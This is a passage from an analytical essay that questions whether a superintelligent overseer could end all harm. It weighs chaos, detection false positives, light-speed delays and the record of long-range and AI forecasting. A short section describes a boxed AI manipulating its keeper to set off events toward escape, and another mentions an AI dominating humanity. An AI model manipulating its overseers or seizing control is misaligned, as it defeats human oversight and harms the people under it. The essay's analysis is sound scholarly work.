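Unlike a storm, an attacker tries to avoid being stopped. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers pointed out that opponents who react faster than a superintelligence can cancel its influence even if they are much less intelligent. They can also make themselves unpredictable by basing their choices on random numbers.

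Suppose a terrorist rolls dice to decide which of 1,000 reservoirs to poison. Even an overseer that reasons perfectly has no better chance than anyone else of guessing the right one. Guarding 100 reservoirs would give it a 10% chance of stopping him, and guarding all 1,000 would remove the need to guess. Resources can replace foresight when the overseer can list everything that needs protection, but a list of everything that anyone might harm would be very long.

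It is uncertain how predictable people are when they aren't using dice. In *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson report both chaotic and non-chaotic processes at every scale, from molecules to societies. They reject the idea that people are wholly unpredictable, since some human behaviour is easy to foresee long in advance. They think chaos likely makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but say its effect on the brain as a whole is partly an open problem.

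Chaos is the greatest problem for plans that nobody can correct along the way. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper that slightly changes his tone of voice in his next conversation, setting off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. The AI would have to predict the whole chain from inside the box. An AI that stayed in contact with the keeper would have a far easier task, because it could adjust its approach after every reply.

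One reader found this mildly reassuring, because if an AI has to keep renewing its influence, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear someone's mind of it. Others replied that people are easy to manipulate, and that a brilliant person in sole charge of much less able people could control them without detailed predictions. The second point is convincing about control, since an AI could dominate humanity without knowing what each person will do next. But to protect everyone, it would need to know who is about to hurt whom.

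An overseer with imperfect information will raise false alarms, however well it reasons. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, will commit a violent attack today. The overseer can detect warning signs in 99% of them, but 0.1% of everyone else shows the same signs. It would flag 7,920 attackers and about eight million innocent people. If those signs are the only evidence, no amount of reasoning can separate the two groups. The overseer could wait for clearer evidence, but the clearest evidence often comes only when the attack begins, and the overseer may then have only seconds to respond.

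### Three minutes to Mars

Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. If a man on Mars starts to sabotage an airlock, an overseer on Earth can't learn of it for at least 3 minutes, and its response takes at least another 3 to arrive. When the planets are furthest apart, the round trip takes about 44 minutes. The overseer can't stop an act that ends before its response arrives, unless it predicted the act or left something on Mars to prevent it.

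How much a delay matters depends on how fast errors grow. If they grow tenfold a day, as in the storm example, an error grows by only about 7% in 44 minutes, so the overseer could manage the system from another planet. In a fight where errors grow tenfold a minute, an error would grow by a factor of 10⁴⁴ in that time, and the overseer's instructions would be useless when they arrived.

Distance would limit an overseer even on Earth. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 67 thousandths of a second to reach the far side of the planet along the surface. A pistol bullet crosses ten metres in about 30 thousandths of a second, so a computer in Sydney could not receive word that someone in London had fired until after the bullet had hit.

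One solution is to put a monitor wherever harm could happen. Monitors on Mars could respond within a fraction of a second, but only if they could act without permission from an overseer on Earth. Each would need enough force to stop an attacker and enough judgement to recognize one. A faulty monitor would have the same force, and the overseer would learn of the fault minutes later, too late to prevent the harm.

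Using several independent monitors brings back the problem that a single overseer was supposed to solve. The more monitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one becomes an aggressor, as with Yudkowsky's deck of cards.

Requiring two monitors to agree before either uses force would make mistaken force less likely, but they would miss more real attacks. Suppose that each monitor wrongly identifies an attack in one of every 1,000 harmless situations and misses one real attack in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the pair will wrongly use force once in a million harmless situations but miss about two real attacks in 100. Another safeguard is to limit what a monitor can do. One that can only close airlock doors could do less damage if it went wrong, but it couldn't stop a stabbing.

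### Which harms could it prevent?

An overseer would do best against harms that develop slowly, in plain view and close to its machines. A famine takes months to develop, and failed crops are visible from the air, so the overseer would have time to send food. If it looked often enough, it would also find cracks in a dam and most cancers early. Chaos hardly matters in these cases, because the overseer could check its work and correct it many times before anyone died.

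An overseer could also prevent much of the harm from events that it could not foresee. For example, builders can make houses that will survive an earthquake without knowing when it will happen. This kind of preparation works against any danger whose general type and greatest likely strength are known, but it would fail against an earthquake stronger than the houses were built for.

The hardest harms to prevent are sudden, hidden or distant ones, such as a blow struck in anger, an attack prepared in secret or a fall in a remote place. The overseer could make them much rarer by removing weapons, placing monitors nearby and keeping medical help within reach. It could eliminate them only by controlling people so closely that the control might count as a harm.

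Even very rare harms add up across a large population. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident on any given day, about eight people would die every day, or nearly 3,000 a year. That is far fewer than die in accidents now. For an even chance of a year without any such deaths, each person's daily risk would have to fall to about one in four trillion.

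## Why do forecasters distrust predictions past a singularity?

The sixth premise of the overseer argument is that people can know a superintelligence will succeed without knowing its methods. The event horizon thesis casts doubt on this premise because it holds that humans cannot predict what will happen after superintelligence arrives. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* describes the expected result as alien, and as unpredictable in a way that the results of earlier inventions were not. People in 1900 didn't foresee how cars would change cities, but the people who built and drove the cars at least thought in familiar ways.

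The main argument for the thesis is short:

1. Suppose that a woman could always predict what a superintelligence would do.
2. Whenever she had a decision to make, she could work out what the superintelligence would choose and choose the same.
3. Her decisions would then be as good as the superintelligence's, so she would be a superintelligence herself.
4. No human is a superintelligence, so no human can always predict one.

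This argument extends the earlier point about copying Deep Blue's moves from chess to every kind of decision. It shows that people cannot always predict a superintelligence, which is much weaker than showing that they never can. An amateur could predict most of a chess champion's moves without being nearly as good a player. Suppose he guesses 90% of them, because many are obvious, such as recapturing a piece. If he played in the champion's place, he would still go wrong about four times in a 40-move game, which is enough to lose.

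The argument is also about predicting a superintelligence's particular choices rather than their results. LessWrong's entry accepts that someone who knows a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, as in Vingean uncertainty.

### Less understandable or unknowable?

Yudkowsky separates two versions of the thesis. In the core version, minds better than ours will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. In the strong version, the future after their arrival is "absolutely unpredictable".

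Vinge usually gets the credit for the strong version, but he defended a milder one in an email debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He liked speculating about the world afterwards, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so. Among some possibilities he ranked, he put a very fast takeoff from networks of many small devices first, and no Singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software, second. He gave no probabilities and called betting on the matter "really foolish now".

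Vinge often compared humans facing superintelligence to animals facing humans. Hal Finney, a programmer, concluded from this comparison during the debate that humans might predict a few simple things about superintelligences without understanding their thoughts. Insects understand nothing about people, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world that works fairly well on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive among us.

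But insects got their instincts through millions of years of trial and error, and humans would have no such experience of superintelligence. The instincts also fail when people do something new. The Rocky Mountain locust once formed some of the largest swarms on record. It died out around 1900, probably because settlers ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs, a threat it couldn't escape by avoiding large animals.

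### Trends from before the change

Even someone who rejects the strong thesis may distrust forecasts about the aftermath, because the usual forecasting methods work badly there.

Many AI forecasts extend a trend. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Models have become predictably more capable as they have grown. The paper warns that these regularities describe past data and are "not immutable rules".

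Another problem with forecasting past a singularity is that all the data come from years when humans did most of the research. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes how fast human engineers improved chips. As Yudkowsky points out, anyone who extends it to 2099 assumes that smarter minds will not change the pace. Ord's point about finite measurements also applies, since very different futures could fit the same past data.

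In the 1998 debate, the economist Robin Hanson used historical data to question some participants' expectation that progress would speed up along with computers. He argued that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the previous 100,000 years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of ever faster computers had barely changed the rate of growth. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter.

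Forecasters can do better by modelling the process that produces a trend, and they may then find it easier to predict how far progress will go than how fast. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, gives an example. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, and then AIs make research 100 times as fast. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would hit them after 18 to 37 days. In either case, the cost falls by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000. A forecaster who was wrong about the speed by a factor of 100 could still be right about where progress stops, if the estimate of five to ten years was sound.

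### A sample of two revolutions

Forecasters often begin by asking how frequently something has happened in similar cases, called the reference class. For the Singularity, the usual candidates are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Hanson later estimated that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and the shift to industry sped it up another 60-fold. If a third such shift sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

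One test of this method is to use the first revolution to predict the second. An observer in 1700 who expected another 250-fold jump would have predicted an economy that doubled every 3.6 years. The actual doubling time was about four times as long, a respectable result for such a crude method. But the observer could not have predicted when the jump would come, because one past jump gives no interval to measure.

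The method is also a poor guide to harm. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them, although the farmers were far more numerous. A forecaster who correctly predicted faster growth might still have been wrong to predict better lives. Even if both revolutions had reduced suffering from the start, two successes would be weak evidence that the next one would too. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* cases as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 75% here.

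Both revolutions also left humans as the most intelligent beings on the planet. The Singularity is by definition the point at which humans no longer are, and this is its most important difference from the two revolutions.

Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, suggested a reference class that avoids this objection. He argued that companies are already superhuman, since they make things no single person can fully understand, such as a Boeing 747. People still predict a lot about them. Anyone could have predicted that Boeing would try to sell aircraft, even though nobody outside the company could have listed its design decisions.

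But companies rely on human brains, and they have to obey courts and keep their staff. A sensible forecaster would use several imperfect reference classes and look for conclusions that more than one supports. The revolutions suggest that growth could accelerate a great deal, and companies suggest that knowing an agent's goals helps to predict what it will do. In neither class has anyone ended all harm, even locally.

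### Six steps at 70%

A forecast about the distant aftermath of a singularity usually depends on many things going as expected. For an overseer to end all harm, an AI must improve itself far beyond human ability, turn that ability into powerful technology, gain control before any rival, mean well, keep both its control and its goals, and be able to prevent every harm. If each step has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the outcome is unlikely even though each step is likely.

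Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecasting system that applied this reasoning to a far smaller task. It gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, because several difficult conditions all had to hold. One obstacle was that more than 200 viruses cause colds.

People often misuse this method by estimating each step independently, even though success at one step can make the next much more likely. For example, an AI that had already gained control of the world would probably have powerful technology. The table keeps the first step at 70% and varies the chance of each later step.

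| Chance of each later step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 95% | 54% |

A forecaster can also make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, which Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone in 1961 could have split a Moon landing into 20 steps, given each a 90% chance and arrived at a 12% chance of success. And there may be several ways to reach the same result. Three independent routes with a 12% chance each would give about a 32% chance that at least one works.

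These replies support the modest claim more than the strong one. An AI could become very powerful by many routes, and a failure on one would not block the others. But ending *every* harm requires the last step in the chain, which has no substitute.

### Forecasts that nobody will score

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities and receive scores, may have to wait centuries to find out on some questions about advanced AI. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is about the time between an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, and superintelligence. The site schedules its resolution for 2200. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), which is about a superintelligence that answers questions,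 is scheduled for resolution in 2300.

Some outcomes would also prevent anyone from scoring the forecast. A user of the site posted the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), on which nobody could ever collect points for a correct "yes". This distorts forecasters' incentives under the common *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a 20% chance. If humans survive, she scores 0.04 for reporting 20% and a perfect 0 for reporting 0%. If they don't survive, nobody calculates her score, so she does best by reporting 0% whatever she believes.

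In October 2026, 168 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%. The scoring gave them no incentive to answer honestly, though they may have done so.

Betting money has the same drawback, though the sceptic can avoid it by paying first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans had not died out by 2030. Ignoring interest, that would be a fair bet for someone who put the chance of extinction at 50%. But a single bet doesn't give either man a track record.

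Forecasters can also make predictions about earlier stages and learn from the results. *AI 2027* makes concrete predictions partly so that people can judge years later who was right. A good record on the early stages is some evidence that a forecaster reasons well, but it is weaker evidence that their predictions past the singularity are right, because the trends that made the early stages predictable may no longer hold.

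### Outcomes missing from the list

A forecaster can assign probabilities only to outcomes she has thought of. If she lists four possible futures and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%, she has implicitly ruled out everything else.

She can add a fifth entry, "something I haven't thought of", but it is hard to know what probability to give it. It is also hard to revise that probability as evidence arrives, because she would need to know how likely the evidence would be if the unknown outcome were on its way, and nobody can estimate that for an outcome they cannot describe.

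Some philosophers and statisticians therefore recommend *imprecise probabilities*, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the forecaster gives the unlisted outcomes a total chance of between 20% and 60%, and gives one listed future half of the remainder. That future's chance is then between 20% and 40%.

The case for giving probabilities as ranges goes back to an example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to choose. Giving both urns a probability of 50% seems to hide the difference between knowing the odds and having no idea of them, while a range of 0% to 100% for the second urn shows that difference.

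The philosopher Adam Elga raised a difficulty for this view in 2010. Suppose someone gives a range of 10% to 80% for the claim that superintelligence will leave most people better off. She is offered two bets:

- The first wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true.
- The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

On average, the first bet loses $5 at 80% and the second loses $7.50 at 10%. Her range gives her grounds to refuse each bet, but refusing both is foolish because taking both guarantees a $5 gain. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, since the first bet is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%.

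Defenders of ranges can reply that she should consider the two bets together and accept both. That works when she knows both are coming, but people often have to make decisions one at a time. A government deciding whether to fund AI safety research has to spend the money or keep it, and either choice implies some view of the odds, even if nobody writes a number down.

Single numbers can also express ignorance better than Ellsberg's example suggests. If someone draws a red ball from the first urn and puts it back, the chance of red on the next draw is still 50%. After the same draw from the second urn, someone who began by treating every mixture as equally likely should say 67%. The two original forecasts of 50% therefore differed, because new evidence could change the second much more easily.

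A best guess is therefore still useful past the Singularity, as long as the forecaster explains how little it would take to change it. The overseer argument needs much more confidence than a wide range or an easily changed guess can justify, because its supporters want people to stop asking how the AI would succeed.

### If nothing can be known, neither can omnipotence

When asked how an AI could get round thermodynamics or stop a murder in a remote village, supporters of the overseer argument often answer that humans cannot imagine what a superintelligence might do. But if humans can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they cannot know that it will contain an omnipotent overseer or that harm will have ended. The strong thesis also rules out confident predictions of extinction.

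A supporter could fall back on the core version of the thesis, which allows some predictions, but would then have to show that the end of all harm is one of them. Conservation of energy has far more evidence behind it than any claim about what a superintelligence will achieve. Anyone who accepts some predictions about the world after a singularity should therefore be readier to accept that energy will still be conserved than that an AI will be omnipotent.

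Over about seven pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expects a benevolent AI to build a Sysop, lists the steps by which it would transform the Solar System, and predicts endless growth for every human being. He ends the passage by admitting that "we really don't know what lies on the other side of the Singularity". He also rejects one version of the scenario, in which many communities set their own rules on top of the Sysop's, partly because it "doesn't seem strange enough to represent a real future". By that test, he should also have doubted the Sysop, since it closely resembles the administrator of a computer network in 2001.

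These statements conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky presented the detailed predictions as his own opinion. He concluded from his ignorance that programmers must build an AI that can make sound decisions without them, including a decision not to take power, because they cannot foresee what it will face. This is a good argument for careful design, but it is not evidence that the design would succeed. He also relied on a prediction when he judged that such an AI could handle any possibility humans can understand, or at least admit that it could not.

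### Conditional forecasts, scenarios and bounds

Forecasters can say something useful about the aftermath without claiming to foresee it. One way is a *conditional forecast*, which estimates one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 conditional questions, most of which assume that AGI has not caused human extinction.

In October 2026, the median forecast was that five years after AGI, the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year and about 40% of Americans covered by the employment figures would have jobs. The median forecast for deaths from infectious disease was 71 a year per 100,000 people, or more than six million a year in the population of 8.8 billion forecast on the same site. Only 14 people had answered the disease question, and AGI need not be superintelligent, but these forecasters evidently did not expect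 infectious disease to vanish soon after AGI arrived.

The forecasts apply only if AGI does not cause extinction. If it did so in a third of all possible futures, they would describe only the other two thirds.

A *scenario* is a detailed story about one possible future. CFG, a European think tank, offers its AI scenarios as plausible paths that show where people will face important decisions, not as predictions. Writing a scenario can reveal gaps in a general argument, such as who controls the electricity supply at each stage. But each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, even though readers may find it more convincing.

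The engineer Eric Drexler developed a third method, which he called *exploratory engineering*. It uses well-tested physics to work out what future machines could do, long before anyone can build them. Engineers using this method choose designs that are easy to analyse and leave large margins for error. A single workable design shows that at least that much is possible, so it doesn't have to be the best one.

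Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on spaceflight, published in 1903, is an early case. His rocket equation gives the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses on the way up, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The fuelled rocket must therefore have about 8.5 times its empty mass, which is difficult but plausible. Tsiolkovsky could show that known physics allowed spaceflight, but he could not have predicted that the Soviet Union would put a satellite into orbit in 1957.

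Drexler applied the method to nanotechnology in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He analysed computers made of tiny sliding rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate, although he expected electronic computers to be faster. Such a result can still be wrong. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines could not place atoms as precisely as Drexler's plans required, and the two men never settled their dispute.

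Exploratory engineering gives a lower bound on future technology, because feats that have a sound design are probably possible. Physical laws give an upper bound, because feats that break a well-tested law are probably impossible. Forecasters don't know which feats in between are possible. Strict omnipotence is above the upper bound. Nobody has produced even a rough design for a system that prevents all harm.

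### Where current forecasts stop

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first-named writer of *AI 2027*, set out to forecast events up to AGI and beyond. He stopped at 2026 because he "chickened out", as he put it in an online discussion of *AI 2027*.

*AI 2027*, a later scenario, continues past superintelligence, but it describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. During 2027, AI begins to speed up AI research in the story, and the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so a change that takes a year in the story might take ten weeks or five years. It compares its task with predicting a third world war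 and calls it "impossible", though still worth attempting. It offers two endings beyond 2027, and the grimmer one runs to 2030.

The same group runs a four-hour exercise in which participants play companies and governments. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, the last point at which the organizers think they have anything like a robust prediction. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme measures. The group has run the exercise more than 30 times, and the results have differed. Most runs end when superintelligence arrives, while the overseer argument is about what happens after that.

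The *International AI safety report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence for governments, covers only the period to 2030. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers, it presents four scenarios developed by the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the first, AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2025, and in the last it reaches human level or beyond. Hobbs and colleagues, who wrote the OECD's analysis, found too little evidence to rule out any of the four and did not assign them probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress even to 2030.

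Metaculus publishes probabilities, and its forecasters have become more certain about when AGI will arrive than about what will follow. The table compares their forecasts from October 2025 and October 2026. The ranges cover the middle half of the combined forecast.

| Question | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When will the first general AI system arrive? | June 2033 (2028 to 2045) | November 2030 (2028 to 2036) |
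| How long from weak AGI to superintelligence? | 33 months (9 to 135) | 28 months (8 to 117) |

In one year, the range for the arrival date shrank by about half, from almost 17 years to less than nine. The range for the gap hardly changed in relative terms, and its upper end is still about 14 times its lower end. The question about the gap also has an upper limit of 600 months, or 50 years. In one snapshot, about 12% of the probability lay beyond that limit, where 51 years and never count as the same answer.

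## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Every long-range forecast that anyone has scored was about a world in which humans were the most intelligent beings, so the record is only indirect evidence of how well people can forecast the aftermath of a singularity. It shows how well they predict distant events in ordinary times, and there is little reason to expect them to do better once smarter minds are in charge.

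Old forecasts are also hard to score, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Many are too vague to judge true or false, and the figures needed to check a precise one may be secret, unreliable or no longer available.

For the 1892 exhibition in Chicago, the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world a century later. They expected railways and pneumatic tubes to be the main forms of transport, governments to be smaller, and trade to end war. None foresaw the computer, according to *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* in Communications of the ACM. The forecast about war resembles the overseer argument in predicting the end of a great harm, but two world wars followed it.

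### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored forecasts systematically instead of relying on such anecdotes. For a project called Expert Political Judgment, he collected 27,450 forecasts from 284 experts. Most of the questions were about politics and economics over the next one to five years, such as whether a leader would lose office.

Tetlock's experts had trouble beating people from other fields, and trouble beating a formula that assumed things would change as often as they had before. Tetlock rejects the common summary, repeated in Communications of the ACM, that the experts did no better than random guessing. A formula based on past frequencies is much better than guessing at random. Accuracy fell as the events got further away, but the main project had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

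Tetlock's main measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over a forecaster's questions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose that in 1997 a woman estimated the chance that each of four countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years.

| Country | Her forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 70% | 1 | 0.09 |
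| North Korea | 60% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Iran | 30% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Sweden | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Her score is 0.34/4, or 0.085. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone certain that nothing would change would score 0.5, because two of the four countries changed.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had put some longer-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. By 2022, he could score their answers for 25 years ahead, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

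The questions were about things that change slowly. A specialist might know which countries were likely to build nuclear weapons, though nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years in advance. Each group estimated the chance that each of 21 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

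The table gives average Brier scores. The "average rate" column shows the score for assigning every candidate a probability equal to the actual frequency of change, which no one could have known beforehand.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Average rate | "Nothing will change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
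| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even at 25 years, the nuclear specialists' forecasts had half the error of simply predicting the average rate. They had given an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to the rest. On borders, specialists were no better than other forecasters, and at 25 years both groups only slightly beat the average rate. Both subjects change slowly, but expertise helped with only one of them, and the forecasters' qualifications would not have shown in advance which one.

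This evidence is weak because only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, the two groups had just 15 nuclear specialists between them, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

Their results on nuclear war are a better guide to what might go wrong with forecasts about a singularity, because they show how a single rare event can overturn a good record. In 1997, the specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The other forecasters said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

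The Brier score is also a weak test of forecasts about catastrophes. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.90 and someone who gave it 1% scores 0.98, almost the same. Tetlock and his co-authors recommend a logarithmic score for such cases, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened. The two forecasters would then score 3.0 and 4.6, which penalizes the second much more heavily.

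### Ninety-five dates for AI

Early forecasts of AI did worse than those of Tetlock's nuclear specialists. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, including 95 estimates of when AI would match human thinking. The paper reduced each estimate to a single date and compared experts' dates with everyone else's.

Armstrong and Sotala could not tell experts' predictions about AI from those of non-experts. Experts contradicted one another as widely as non-experts did, and their predictions looked just like earlier ones that had failed. The most common prediction among both groups was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

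Forecasters continued for some time to put AI about 20 years away. According to the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), 1,714 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated an even chance of human-level machines by 2047, 24 years ahead.

Other forecasts have since broken the pattern of AI always being 20 years away. In the year to October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system went from almost eight years away to about four.

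The site's forecast for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", moved the other way for part of that time. *Futures of Intelligence* gives a median of February 2028 as of February 2026, and Metaculus' own question list showed August 2028 in late July, so the milestone remained about two years away. The two questions define AI differently, so the forecasts don't contradict each other, but anyone who followed only one would have been misled about which way opinion was moving.

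Forecasters have also begun to predict test scores, prices and revenues a few years ahead, so they can find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala could study only predicted dates, most of which were still in the future.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest exercise of this kind is a tournament about threats to humanity, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. It brought together 80 *superforecasters*, who had proven records on other questions, and 89 experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they could change their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

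By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had improved much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
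| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake than as four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four results would occur, but that calculation is valid only if the results were independent.

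The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

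Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, which suited these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

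The organizers compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, hoping to learn whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. They found almost no connection. So neither supporters nor critics of the overseer argument can use a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks to settle what a superintelligence would do.

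### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compared its own scenario, *AI 2027*, with events. For each measurable prediction, it calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. If the scenario had a quantity rising by 10 points over a period and it rose by 6, the pace would be 60%. Averaged over several categories, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

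The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, though its market value rose later than in the scenario.

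The average depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders preferred to weight each category equally to keep that one from dominating. Weighting each prediction equally would have given an average pace of 75%. The graders were also assessing their own predictions.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. The project calculated that at 65% of that pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When it also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

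In August 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast, which would mean AI takes over programming in mid-2027. At 60%, that would happen in early 2028.

The writers partly expected a slow pace. Eli Lifland, one of them, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but faster than their medians by the time they published it.

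Their own forecasts have also kept moving. Throughout 2025, they expected AI later and later. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

### Too fast and too slow

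These two examples don't show a consistent bias that could be corrected for. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, while *AI 2027* overestimated it, according to its first grading.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents erred in both directions. They expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. A writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence found the same combination of errors in her own answers to the survey. She noted that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical usefulness.

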